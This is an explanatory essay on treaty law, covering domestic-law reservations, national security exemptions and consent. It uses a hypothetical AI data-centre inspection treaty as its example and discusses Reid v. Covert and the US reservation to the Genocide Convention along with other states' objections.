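# Domestic-law reservations, national security exemptions and consent in AI treaties

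## How states bind themselves by treaty and how they limit what they accept

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds them because they consent to it. Many states limit their consent. Some make a domestic-law reservation, declaring when they join that their constitution or other internal law prevails over the treaty. Others rely on security exemptions, clauses in the treaty that free a party from duties on national security grounds. Both devices would matter for an AI safety agreement because it would affect private companies, which have constitutional rights in many countries, and military programmes.

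Suppose that twelve states conclude a treaty requiring each party to admit international inspectors to any data centre that trains AI models above a set size. State A ratifies it without comment. Two years later, the inspectors ask to visit a company's site and A's government refuses. It explains that the constitution protects the company's premises from searches without a warrant, and that part of the site also works for the army. A does not announce that it is leaving the treaty, and its delegates still attend the meetings and read the inspection reports on the other parties. Can a state remain a party on those terms?

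### Signature, ratification and the duty to perform

Most of the rules that bear on A's position are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties by the United Nations' count. Much of it restates customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice, so states outside the convention cannot simply ignore it. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty database entry, describes the convention as a codification of custom that was already binding.

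A state usually joins a large treaty in two steps. A representative signs the text, and the government later ratifies it. A state that has signed subject to ratification is not yet a party. Its one duty in the meantime is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (its essential aims), and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. Ratification is the usual way for a state to consent to be bound, which means formally accepting the treaty's duties. The state becomes a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it.

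The word "ratification" can be confusing because it refers to the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, but many constitutions also use it for a vote in parliament. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), the basis for the Vienna Convention, distinguishes the two. The parliamentary vote is a matter of internal law. Other states consider only the international act, typically the deposit of a document with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. In the Commission's view, the deposit creates the legal tie at once, even before the other states learn of it.

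Three articles of the Vienna Convention govern A's refusal. Under article 26, parties must perform a treaty in force in good faith. The International Law Commission took this to require more than obeying the words, and cited interwar rulings that a state may not evade a duty by applying a clause only literally. If A let the inspectors into the lobby but kept the server halls locked, it would satisfy the literal duty to admit them and still be in breach.

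Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. A therefore cannot use its constitution as a defence against the other eleven parties. This does not make the treaty superior to the constitution inside A, where the courts may forbid the search and the police may have to obey them. But A still owes the other parties the inspection, and it is responsible for removing the domestic obstacle, for example by amending a statute or setting up a warrant procedure.

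Article 27 has one stated qualification, in article 46, and governments in difficulty are likely to reach for it. A state may disown its consent on the ground that it gave that consent in violation of its internal law, but only under narrow conditions:

- the rule it broke must concern competence to conclude treaties, meaning who may commit the state and by what procedure;
- the rule must be of fundamental importance;
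- the violation must have been manifest, so that any state acting normally and in good faith would have seen it.

Ratification by a head of state alone might meet these conditions if the constitution plainly requires a vote of parliament. A's complaint does not meet them, because its constitution restricts what the police may do at a data centre, not who may sign treaties. The International Law Commission made much the same distinction between laws that limit a government's power to enter into treaties and laws that only limit its power to enforce them at home.

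The International Law Commission chose this narrow rule after first adopting a broader one. Under its 1951 draft, a treaty bound a state only if the state had consented in accordance with its constitutional law. By 1966 a majority opposed this approach. Constitutions are often unclear about which treaties need a vote, and it would be improper for one government to audit another's internal procedures. The time between signature and ratification exists partly so that each state can check its own. The Commission also found several claims that a treaty was void on constitutional grounds, but no case in which the other side had accepted one. It added that most of the governments making such claims had wanted to escape the treaty for other reasons. It conceded that the case law was thin, with two arbitral awards (1912 and 1924) rejecting the plea and two others (1888 and 1928) containing remarks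 in its favour. Even so, the states that finished the text in 1969 tightened the rule further by adding the requirement of "fundamental importance", which does not appear in the 1966 draft.

Article 46 is a poor tool for a state that wants to remain a party, for two further reasons. Under article 45, a state can no longer invoke article 46 if, knowing the facts, it behaves as though the treaty were valid, and two years of attending meetings could well count as such conduct. A successful plea also normally invalidates the state's consent to the whole treaty, so A would escape the inspections by ceasing to count as a party at all.

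### Five ways to limit a duty

A could have protected itself in other ways, some harder than others. The table compares five of them, using the Vienna Convention's rules where the treaty does not set its own.

| Device | When | Who must agree | Does A stay a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | On signing or joining; A must confirm at ratification one that it made on signing | Each other state may accept or object; twelve months' silence counts as acceptance | Yes, once at least one other state accepts |
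| Scope exclusion | During negotiation, in the text | Every state that joins, since it accepts the text | Yes |
| Security exception | In the text from the start; A relies on it when a case arises | Every state that joins accepts the clause; a particular use needs approval only if the clause requires it | Yes |
| Suspension | After the treaty is in force | Nobody further if the treaty allows it or A establishes a recognised ground; otherwise all the parties | Yes, though its duties pause |
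| Withdrawal | After the treaty is in force, usually on notice | Nobody further if the treaty allows it; otherwise, with narrow exceptions, all the parties | No |

To make a *reservation*, A would have sent a statement with its ratification saying that it would not admit inspectors where its constitution forbids entry. Article 2(1)(d) defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state on joining purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. Under the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*, which reproduces guidelines from the International Law Commission, a statement that a government calls a declaration or interpretation is also a reservation if its author intends that legal effect. If A merely announced that its commerce ministry would receive the inspectors, the statement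 would describe domestic arrangements and would not be a reservation.

If State B accepts State A's reservation, the inspection duty shrinks to the same extent for B in its dealings with A. Under the Centre for International Law's text of the guidelines, a state that has already consented to be bound may add a reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other contracting state opposes it. A's excuse two years later therefore cannot count as a late reservation if any of the other eleven states objects. Even a timely reservation is valid only if it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, among other limits.

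A *scope exclusion* would be a clause in the treaty itself stating that it does not apply to data centres used for national defence. The Centre for International Law's text lists such clauses among the alternatives to reservations because they can achieve comparable results. Unlike a reservation, the exclusion is available to all twelve states, and all twelve read it before they joined. Inspectors have no right under the treaty to enter an excluded site, so A does not breach the treaty by keeping them out. The existing AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention, excludes national defence in this way.

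Under a *security exception*, the treaty still covers the site. The text might provide that nothing in it prevents a party from refusing a visit where refusal is necessary to protect its essential security interests. A must then admit inspectors, but may refuse them when the stated conditions hold. In principle, the other parties can ask whether the conditions do hold, for example whether the site is really military and whether a visit would really expose anything. How useful it is to ask depends on the wording, and above all on whether the clause lets A decide for itself if the conditions hold.

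*Suspension* would mean that A stops admitting inspectors for a time while remaining a party, perhaps because B has been hiding its own data centres. The Vienna Convention allows suspension if the treaty provides for it, if all the parties agree, or on a short list of grounds that includes another party's material breach and temporary impossibility of performance. The list does not include a conflict with the state's own constitution or national security as such. A state relying on one of the convention's grounds must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

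*Withdrawal* is the only one of the five devices by which A gives up its seat. Most of the argument over it concerns treaties with no exit clause. By default, a party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal also covers the whole treaty unless the text or the parties provide otherwise, so A could not withdraw from the inspection article and keep the rest. When a state joins, its consent to part of a treaty is likewise effective only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree, though reservations have separate rules.

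In the opening example, A made no reservation, its treaty contained no exemption, and it neither suspended the treaty nor withdrew from it. As a party, A clearly owes the inspection and is in breach. The case would be harder if A had given some notice of a limit, or if the treaty contained a clause A could invoke.

### Two senses of consent

Those cases are hard because both sides can appeal to consent. In 1950 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state could be a party to the Genocide Convention while keeping a reservation that only some parties rejected. The Court's *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951) begins with two principles. The first is that a state cannot be bound without its consent, so no reservation can take effect against a state that has not agreed to it. The second is that the parties to a multilateral treaty freely agree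 to its clauses, so none of them may "frustrate or impair" its purpose by unilateral decision.

Consent therefore has two senses. A state's *own consent* means that it is bound only by what it accepted, and its *partners' consent* means that the other states accepted only the bargain disclosed to them. Both lead to the same result when a state ratifies a clear text without qualification. If state A accepts inspections this way and state B relies on that acceptance, neither sense gives A an excuse to refuse them.

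When a state limits its consent to a treaty by reference to its own law, respecting that consent can mean overriding another state's. Suppose state A ratifies with the statement that nothing in the treaty requires any action its constitution forbids. A never agreed to inspections that its courts would block, so if the other parties hold it to the full duty, they bind it to something it expressly refused. But state B opened its own data centres in exchange for access to A's. B cannot tell from A's statement which sites are closed, and A's courts may close more next year. Giving the statement full effect would therefore hold B to a bargain whose terms it never saw.

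The older practice avoided the clash by letting a reservation take effect only if every party accepted it. No party was bound by terms it had not agreed to, but a single objector could keep a state out of the treaty. The majority of the Court thought this too rigid for a convention meant to be universal. Four judges disagreed. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* (1951), they held that unanimous consent was already the law, and they saw a "fundamental difference" between reservations that a treaty permits in advance and a state's later claim that its own reservation fits the treaty's purpose. Negotiators who permit a reservation in the text have decided that they would rather have a state in the treaty without certain provisions than not have it at all, but they have made no such decision about a reservation the state devises itself.

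The Vienna Convention is closer to the majority's view, and in one respect it moved further towards the reserving state at the last stage of drafting. Under the International Law Commission's 1966 text, an objection by B would have kept the treaty from entering into force between A and B unless B indicated otherwise. The Convention reverses this presumption, so the treaty is in force between them unless B definitely says that it is not. The provisions that A reserved against do not apply between the two to the extent of the reservation. If B objects without doing so, the sites that A's reservation closed stay closed to B, much as if B had accepted the reservation.

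One exception could matter for AI. A reservation needs every party's acceptance if only a few states negotiated the treaty and its full application among all of them was an essential condition of each one's consent. A twelve-state inspection treaty could plausibly qualify, particularly if its text stated that condition explicitly.

A well-drawn scope exclusion in the treaty text is probably easier to reconcile with both senses of consent, because B read the clause before it ratified. A security exception is harder to reconcile. B agreed that a party may refuse a visit to protect its essential security, but not necessarily that all of A's commercial data centres are essential to A's security, which A may claim once inspectors arrive. If the clause leaves the judgment to A alone, B has consented to a bargain whose extent only A can know and which A can later change.

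## Reid v. Covert and the United States reservation to the Genocide Convention

When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988, it made a reservation that gave its Constitution precedence over the treaty. Defenders of the reservation often argue that the Supreme Court had left the government no choice. They rely on *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about whether the military could try a civilian for murder.

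### What the Court decided in 1957

Clarice Covert killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, on the airbase in England where they lived. She was a civilian, but an Air Force court-martial tried her for murder without a jury, found her guilty despite her plea of insanity and sentenced her to life imprisonment. A military appeal court reversed the verdict because of errors concerning the insanity defence. Before the Air Force could try her again, her lawyer asked a civilian court to release her, arguing that the Constitution forbade the military to try her. The Supreme Court heard her case together with that of Dorothy Smith, a civilian who had killed her husband, an Army officer, in Japan.

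A 1942 executive agreement, an international agreement that the president makes without the Senate, gave American military courts exclusive jurisdiction over crimes that American servicemen or their dependants committed in Britain. In return, the United States promised that those courts would be willing and able to try such people for offences against British law. A similar arrangement applied in Japan. The government argued that Congress could subject dependants to courts-martial because doing so carried out these international promises.

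In June 1956 the Court upheld the military trials. It then reheard the cases and a year later reversed itself by six votes to two, with one justice not taking part. The six agreed on the result but not on the reasons (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States Reports, Volume 354*, 1957).

Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, held that no agreement with another country could give any branch of the government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". The Constitution makes federal laws supreme if Congress passes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but it makes treaties supreme if they are made "under the Authority of the United States". Read literally, that could mean that a treaty need not comply with the Constitution. Black attributed the difference to the drafters' wish to preserve agreements that predated the Constitution, including the peace treaties that ended the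 Revolutionary War. On any other reading, he argued, the president and the Senate could amend the Constitution by treaty without following the amendment procedure. He also pointed out that, inside the United States, a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. Since that Act must comply with the Constitution, it would be odd if the treaty did not have to.

Justices Felix Frankfurter and John Harlan supplied the other two votes on much narrower grounds, holding only that the military could not try civilian dependants for capital crimes in peacetime. Frankfurter weighed Congress's power to regulate the armed forces against the right to a jury, and found little military need for these trials. According to government figures, the Army had considered a full court-martial for murder advisable for only 13 civilians overseas in seven years. Harlan, who had voted the other way in 1956, thought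 that the constitutional guarantees Americans enjoy abroad depend on the circumstances, and he was not ready to rule out courts-martial for lesser offences. Neither based his vote on whether the Constitution overrides treaties. The two dissenters wrote that the cases did not concern the relationship between treaties and the Constitution.

Black's statement about treaties therefore had the support of four of the eight justices who took part, so it is not a holding of the Court. That matters less because Black could cite a long line of earlier decisions to the same effect, and few American lawyers would now defend the opposite view. But the Court has seldom had to rely on the principle. It does not appear ever to have held a treaty unconstitutional, according to Chan Robles' *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*, a copy of an annotated edition of the Constitution. In *Reid*, it refused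 to apply a statute to two women but left the agreement with Britain intact.

Britain could then have complained that the United States had promised courts able to try people like Covert and no longer had any. The opinions do not answer that complaint, and American courts would probably have declined to consider it. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, notes in a commentary on treaties that the courts treat whether the country has broken a treaty obligation to another nation as a political question.

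The ruling did not necessarily put the United States in breach, either. Frankfurter observed that the dispute was over Congress's choice of a military trial, not its power to punish these killings. Congress could look for another kind of trial, or Britain could try the cases itself. By 1957 a NATO agreement had replaced the 1942 arrangement and gave the host country the first right to try dependants for acts that were crimes in both countries. Black mentioned the more drastic remedy of amending the Constitution if the country's foreign commitments could no longer be reconciled with it, and noted that Americans had repealed Prohibition within ten months of Congress acting. His remark is consistent with the international rule that a state must remove domestic obstacles to its duties.

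### From the Bricker Amendment to ratification

The fear that treaties might override the Constitution predated *Reid*. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds. Lower courts had struck down an earlier version as beyond Congress's powers, but this one carried out a treaty covering birds that crossed the Canadian border. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes left open whether a treaty needed anything more than the correct formalities to become supreme law. He said the treaty power had some limits but did not specify them.

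Frank Holman, who became president of the American Bar Association in 1947, campaigned against what he called "treaty law", and the new Genocide Convention was one of his main targets. He suggested that a white motorist who accidentally killed a black child could face extradition to The Hague for genocide. The scenario was far-fetched, since genocide requires intent to destroy a group, but it alarmed Southern senators. They also feared that the convention would give Congress a basis for a federal civil rights law.

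From 1951 Senator John Bricker of Ohio proposed a series of constitutional amendments to limit the treaty power. The best-known version had three main parts:

- no treaty could conflict with the Constitution;
- no treaty would take effect as domestic law without separate legislation;
- no treaty could give Congress powers that it otherwise lacked.

In 1953 Bricker had 63 co-sponsors. Together with his own vote, that was exactly the two-thirds of the Senate needed to pass an amendment. President Eisenhower opposed the amendment because it would restrict the conduct of foreign policy. He also thought the first part was pointless, since it would amend the Constitution to say that nobody may violate the Constitution. In 1954 a version of the amendment fell one vote short in the Senate.

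Black's opinion three years later gave Bricker's supporters much of what they had wanted from the first part of his proposed amendment. Black also read *Missouri v. Holland* narrowly, writing that the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific prohibition in the Constitution and that the dispute had been about powers reserved to the states.

The Senate still took decades to consent to the Genocide Convention. Senator William Proxmire spoke in its favour on every day that the Senate sat between 1967 and 1986, according to the reference entry *Genocide Convention*. The Senate consented in 1986, subject to conditions. One condition, which Henkin (1995) records in *U.S. Ratification of Human Rights Conventions*, was that the president not deposit the instrument of ratification until Congress had passed the criminal legislation that the convention requires. Congress did so, and the United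 States ratified on 25 November 1988, almost forty years after the United Nations had adopted the text.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*, reproduces the American conditions, which include two reservations. Under the first, no dispute involving the United States can go before the International Court of Justice unless the United States specifically consents in that case. Under the second, nothing in the convention "requires or authorizes" the United States to pass a law or take "other action" that its Constitution, "as interpreted by the United States", forbids.

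The government also filed five "understandings" of particular terms, some of which directly address fears from the 1950s. One limits the duty to extradite to acts that are crimes in both countries. Under another, the United States will take part in an international criminal tribunal only under a separate treaty with the Senate's consent. A third defines "mental harm", which critics had found dangerously vague, as permanent impairment of the mind through drugs, torture or similar techniques. These understandings are clear enough for other governments to know how the United States reads the terms, even if they dislike the readings.

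### Does Reid require the reservation?

*Reid* bears on only one of the second reservation's two verbs, "authorizes," which concerns power inside the United States. Even without a reservation, American courts would stop Congress or the president from using the convention to do something the Constitution forbids. The word "authorizes" therefore changed nothing in American law, though it may have reassured senators.

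The word "requires" concerns what the United States owes the other parties. If the convention required an unconstitutional act and the United States had ratified without a reservation, U.S. courts would block the act, but the country would still be responsible to the other parties for failing to perform it, as State A is in the inspection example. The reservation is meant to avoid that responsibility. *Reid* explains how such a conflict could arise, but it does not oblige the United States to shift the burden of that conflict to its treaty partners.

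A better version of the argument starts from the treaty power. Black quoted *Geofroy v. Riggs*, an older decision in which the Court said that this power does not extend to what the Constitution forbids. If the president and the Senate have no authority to promise an unconstitutional act, perhaps they must qualify any promise that might include one. This supports a reservation to an article that conflicts with the Constitution, but it is a weaker reason for a clause covering unspecified conflicts with any article. Other states could probably still hold the United States to an unqualified ratification, because a state may disown its consent on constitutional grounds only if the violation was manifest, and a conflict that the government's own lawyers could not identify beforehand is hardly manifest.

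The most likely conflict was over speech. The convention requires parties to punish direct and public incitement to genocide, and the First Amendment protects much inflammatory speech. But Congress made such incitement a crime in the 1988 implementing law, so it evidently thought the United States could perform this duty within the Constitution. If the government had been less sure, it could have made a reservation about incitement alone.

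There is still a good case for the reservation. A government that expects its courts to block part of a treaty misleads its partners if it ratifies without saying so. By making a reservation, it tells them before they rely on its promise, so they can object or refuse treaty relations. It also avoids making a promise that officials could keep only by breaking domestic law. The strongest argument may be political. The United States had stayed out of the convention for decades, largely because of worries about the Constitution, and the other parties could reasonably prefer that it accept nearly all of the convention rather than none.

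The strength of this defence depends on how much other parties can learn from the warning, and the reservation's last six words, "as interpreted by the United States", make it much less informative. Other parties could not look up the constitutional limits in 1988 and rely on them, because the Supreme Court can change its reading of the Constitution. The text also does not specify which American institution interprets the Constitution, so a president might invoke the reservation before any court had ruled. Because of the first reservation, another party cannot take the question to the International Court of Justice unless the United States agrees.

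The reservation probably removes little from United States obligations under the Genocide Convention in practice, since nobody seriously argues that the Constitution protects mass killing. The same wording could remove much more from an inspection treaty, because the central duty would be to allow entry to private premises, which constitutions commonly restrict.

### How other states responded

Thirteen states responded between December 1989 and October 1991. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists all of their statements as objections, although the statements differ a good deal.

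| State | Response to the second reservation | Treaty relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway | It is subject to the principle that internal law does not excuse non-performance | Not mentioned |
| Ireland | Cannot accept it, because a party may not use internal law to override an agreement | Not mentioned |
| Sweden | Objects, because internal law, including a constitution, does not excuse non-performance | Expressly accepted |
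| Italy, United Kingdom | Object, because it makes the extent of American obligations uncertain | Not mentioned |
| Estonia | Objects on grounds of both uncertainty and internal law | Not mentioned |
| Netherlands | Objects on both grounds | Denied, but because of the first reservation |
| Mexico | Uses both arguments, though its text names the reservation on the International Court of Justice | Expressly accepted |
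| Germany | Reads it as a reference to article V, with no effect on American obligations | Refers to the United States as a party |
| Spain | Takes it to mean that American action will continue to conform to the convention | Not mentioned |

Ireland gave one of the clearest statements of principle, relying on a "generally accepted rule of international law" that a party may not "purport to override the provisions of the Agreement" by invoking its internal law. This is essentially article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but Ireland sensibly presented it as a general rule, because the United States has signed but never ratified the Vienna Convention.

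The United States could reply that the rule prevents a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a duty it has accepted, while a reservation limits which duties it accepts. If the United States never agreed to do anything unconstitutional, it breaks no promise by refusing. Many ordinary reservations exist because of some domestic law, and Ireland is very unlikely to have meant that all of them are improper.

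Venezuela's reservation to the same convention is a more ordinary example. In 1960 it gave notice, regarding the article on extradition, that its laws did not permit the extradition of Venezuelan nationals. Other states could see which duty this affected and who would benefit. Britain refused to accept that reservation too, so precision does not guarantee approval, but Britain could tell what the reservation covered. The American reservation left every article in place and claimed priority for the Constitution over all of them. Ireland's objection is much more convincing against such a claim than it would be against Venezuela's reservation.

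Pakistan also took the broad approach when it joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1996. It declared that its accession was subject to the provisions of its constitution, and several European governments objected. Pakistan's wording is broader than that of the United States because it subjects the whole accession to the constitution, not only actions that the constitution prohibits.

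Britain and Italy objected that they could not tell what the United States had agreed to do, and so what they were being asked to accept. This is perhaps the easiest objection to defend, because it does not depend on how article 27 applies to reservations.

Germany and Spain responded more diplomatically, by interpreting the American reservation in a way that avoided the problem. Germany chose to assume that it only repeated Article V of the convention, which asks parties to pass the necessary laws "in accordance with their respective Constitutions". That would make it harmless. This reading is generous, because Article V concerns how a party legislates, while the reservation also covers "other action" and denies that the convention requires anything the Constitution forbids.

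The objections had little effect on treaty relations. Sweden and Mexico stated that the convention would apply between them and the United States. Most of the other objecting states did not address the question, so the convention was in force between them and the United States by default. Only the Netherlands denied that the United States was a party. It had taken this position since 1966 towards every state that made a reservation about the International Court of Justice. It gave its view of the constitutional reservation only in case the United States withdrew its reservation about the Court.

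It is less clear what each reserving state and objecting state then owed each other. Under the default rule, the reserved provisions do not apply between the two. That works for Venezuela, which named the extradition article. The United States named no article, so an objector would not know which provision had ceased to apply until the Convention conflicted with the US Constitution. Denmark, Finland, Greece and Norway seem to have meant that every provision would still apply, because they made the reservation subject to the rule it appeared to displace. Whether they were entitled to do so depends on whether the reservation was valid, a subject on which the International Law Commission later issued guidelines.

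### Later treaties and narrower conditions

The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 and the Convention against Torture in 1994, tying particular duties in each to particular constitutional limits. Henkin describes how its reservation on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment referred to the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments. The United States also stated that it could apply the death penalty consistently with those amendments, including any constitutional period of confinement before an execution. Henkin traces the wording about confinement to a European Court of Human Rights decision against extraditing a man named Soering to the United States, where he might have spent years on death row.

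The Senate kept the general proviso. It appears to have attached much the same sentence to its consent to both treaties, while directing that the sentence be left out of the instrument of ratification. The legal effect depends on what the president then told the other parties. If the president did not send them the sentence, it is part of American internal law. Other states had nothing to accept or object to, and the United States cannot rely on it against them. But if the president sent it to them when ratifying, they could treat it as a reservation, whatever it was called, provided that the United States meant it to limit its legal duties.

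Specific conditions are easier to judge but not necessarily more acceptable. The Covenant forbids the death penalty for crimes committed under the age of 18. The United States reserved the right to impose it anyway, "subject to its Constitutional constraints" and under "existing or future laws". Henkin found the reference to the Constitution confusing. As he read it, the United States had not even accepted an international duty to do what its Constitution already required, which was to spare people who committed their crimes before turning 16. By the end of 1993, at least ten states had objected to one or more of the American conditions on the Covenant.

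In 1994 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, criticised broadly worded reservations that remove every right that would require a state to change its own law. Henkin quotes the Committee's conclusion that a state making such reservations had accepted "no real international rights or obligations".

This may go slightly too far. Henkin suggests that a state which limits its duties to its present law may be promising not to lower its standards afterwards. That would be a real obligation, though a modest one. Whether a reservation has this effect depends on its wording. A reservation that refers to the constitution as it stood on the day of ratification could set a minimum standard. One that refers to future laws, or to the constitution as the state itself interprets it, sets no minimum, because the state can lower the standard later without breaching its terms.

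Bricker's second demand, that treaties should have no domestic force without legislation, also survived in these ratifications. The United States declared that the Covenant was not "self-executing", meaning that American courts could not apply it directly. Henkin, who subtitled his article "The Ghost of Senator Bricker", argued that this declaration, together with the failure to pass implementing laws promptly, conflicted with the Covenant's requirement that parties provide an effective remedy for violations. He also thought some American conditions could have been much narrower. Under the convention against racial discrimination, for example, the United States could have declined only the duty to prohibit private discrimination that the Constitution protects as part of a person's liberty.

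## When a domestic-law reservation is valid and what follows if it is not

Denmark, Finland, Greece and Norway treated the American reservation as taking nothing away from the Genocide Convention. They could not insist on the full Convention if the reservation was valid and had any effect. For much of the twentieth century, its validity would hardly have mattered, because one state's refusal to accept a reservation was enough to stop it from taking effect.

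### From every party's consent to object and purpose

The older rule got its standard wording from a dispute over an opium convention that Austria signed in 1925, with a reservation rejecting part of the convention's system for controlling the trade. Governments disagreed about whether Austria needed the others' assent. Guerrero and colleagues, the four judges who dissented jointly in 1951, quote the answer that the League of Nations adopted in 1927, which was that every contracting party had to accept the reservation, just as if Austria had proposed it during the negotiations. Otherwise both the reservation and the signature it came with were void. The United Nations took over this practice. The American republics had a looser one, under which a reserving state joined the treaty anyway but had no treaty relations with states that rejected its reservation.

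By the end of 1950, eight states had made eighteen reservations to the Genocide Convention, and all eight had reserved against article IX, which sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. The court's *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), adopted by seven votes to five, replaced the requirement that all parties accept a reservation with a new test. A state whose reservation some parties reject can still be a party if the reservation is compatible with the convention's object and purpose, but not otherwise.

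Besides the wish for universal membership, the majority noted that the drafters had settled the text by a series of majority votes. Outvoted governments might therefore need to make reservations, and several had announced that they would. The judges also thought that the parties to this convention shared a common interest and had no individual ones, so there was no "perfect contractual balance between rights and duties" to protect. But the parties could not have meant to sacrifice the convention's aims to gain more members, so a reservation had to be compatible with those aims.

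The point about balance applies poorly to an inspection treaty, in which each state opens its data centres because the others do. The Court confined its answer to the Genocide Convention, and the Vienna Convention later applied the compatibility test to treaties in general.

Guerrero and colleagues derived the unanimity rule from consent. They saw a reservation as an offer of different terms, which has no effect until all the parties agree to it. The drafters of the Genocide Convention could have given that agreement in advance by listing permitted reservations in the text, but they considered this and decided against it. The dissenters therefore concluded that the usual rule still applied. They found no judgment or textbook that divided a treaty into essential and inessential provisions for this purpose.

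They also doubted that the test would work. The convention's object is obviously to repress genocide, but it was unclear whether that object included the articles on trials, extradition and the Court, which are meant to achieve it. Those were among the articles that states were reserving against. The majority had also left each party to judge a reservation "individually and from its own standpoint", so governments might disagree, perhaps indefinitely, about whether a state was a party. The convention needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, and governments could have disagreed about whether it had them.

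On the law, the majority answered that objections had been too rare for a firm rule of unanimity to develop, and that the American republics followed a different practice. The dissenters have turned out to be largely right about how the test would work. The Court upheld a Rwandan reservation to article IX in 2006, yet the University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* counts about 16 such reservations still in place and about 12 states that object to them.

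### How articles 19 to 21 work

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention lets a state make a reservation on joining a treaty unless one of three bars applies:

- the treaty prohibits the reservation;
- the treaty allows only specified reservations, and this is not one of them;
- the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The first two bars depend on the treaty's text and leave less to argue about. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, rules out almost all reservations. A state cannot avoid such a ban by calling its statement a declaration. Under the Centre for International Law's text of the 2011 Guide to Practice, other states should presume that the statement is not a reservation. The presumption fails if the state that made the statement intends it to exclude or change a duty.

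Article 20 governs acceptance. A reservation that the treaty expressly authorises normally needs no acceptance. Most other reservations need acceptance from only one other state, and twelve months' silence counts as acceptance. A state that joins later may object until the day it joins, even if the twelve months have passed. Article 21 sets out the effects for each pair of states separately.

Suppose that each party to an inspection treaty may send its own inspectors to the others' data centres on 48 hours' notice. State A ratifies with a reservation to that article. Under section 12 of A's constitution, as it stands on the day of ratification, inspectors need a warrant to enter privately owned sites, and a judge will decide on each request within ten days. State B stays silent for a year. State C objects but does not oppose treaty relations with A. Assume that the reservation is valid and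 that the treaty is not one of the few that require every party to accept a reservation.

| Pair | Visits to private data centres | Rest of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A may require a warrant from B's inspectors, and B may require one from A's | Applies |
| A and C | Neither the 48-hour rule nor the warrant rule applies | Applies |
| B and C | 48 hours' notice | Applies |

An objection to a valid reservation is mainly a statement of principle. A never accepted the 48-hour rule and C rejected the replacement, so neither rule applies between them. Oddly, this leaves C with less access to A's private sites than B, which did nothing. C's objection cannot restore the original rule, because under the Guide a party that makes a valid reservation need not perform the treaty without the benefit of that reservation. C could refuse treaty relations with A altogether, but it would then lose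 access to A's government sites as well.

Reciprocity gives states some reason not to make reservations, but it works only for duties that pairs of states owe each other. Human rights treaties are the usual exception, because state B cannot sensibly respond to state A's reservation by mistreating its own population. Where the nature of the duty rules out reciprocity, the other parties still owe the duty in full under the Guide. The same could happen if a single agency carried out the inspections and sent its reports to every party. B could not keep the agency out in response to A's reservation without also denying state C the access it was owed, so B might remain fully open to inspection while A did not.

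### Naming one rule or claiming the whole constitution

The Vienna Convention does not explain how to tell whether a reservation is incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. The International Law Commission worked on this and related questions from 1993 until it adopted its Guide to Practice in 2011. According to the Commission's *Reservations to Treaties*, its members agreed early on to leave the Vienna rules unchanged, and the Commission asked the General Assembly only to take note of the Guide. The Guide is not a treaty, so its guidelines bind states only where they restate existing law.

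Under the Guide, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. Two guidelines matter most for domestic-law reservations. Guideline 3.1.5.2 requires a reservation to be worded so that other states can understand it and, in particular, assess its compatibility with the treaty. Guideline 3.1.5.5 (3.1.11 in an earlier draft) concerns reservations meant to preserve "specific rules" of internal law that are "in force at the time" the state makes the reservation. It allows them only if they leave the treaty's essential elements and general tenor unaffected.

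The other parties can assess A's warrant reservation on these terms by reading section 12, studying how A's judges handle warrants and working out whether ten days would let a company hide a prohibited training run. If so, the reservation may be invalid even though it is precise. A reservation that names one constitutional rule and one treaty article could still defeat the treaty's purpose, for example if the rule barred foreign inspectors from all private property. Under guideline 3.1.5.7, a reservation to a monitoring provision is not incompatible in itself, but it is if that provision is essential to the treaty's reason for existing.

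Suppose A had instead written that nothing in the treaty requires any action its constitution prohibits. Like the American reservation, this one names neither an article nor a rule, and it would cover later changes in the constitution, so the other parties cannot judge how much of the treaty would still apply. Under the Guide, that probably makes the reservation invalid, because guideline 4.5.1 treats a reservation that fails the Guide's conditions as void. Reading guideline 3.1.5.2 only as drafting advice would make the vaguest reservations the hardest to challenge, which cannot be the intention.

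Some treaties address the problem in their own text. Guerrero and colleagues noted that the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) allows a reservation to a particular provision only to the extent that a law "then in force" conflicts with it. The Convention also forbids reservations "of a general character" and requires a brief statement of the law concerned. Under this clause, A could make a reservation for its warrant rule but not a general one for its constitution.

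Governments have reached similar conclusions without such a clause. Singapore made a reservation to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that invoked constitutional limits on the obligations it could accept. Belgium replied that the reservation was contrary to the convention's purposes and had no effect in international law, according to the International Law Commission (2010) in its commentary on a draft of the Guide.

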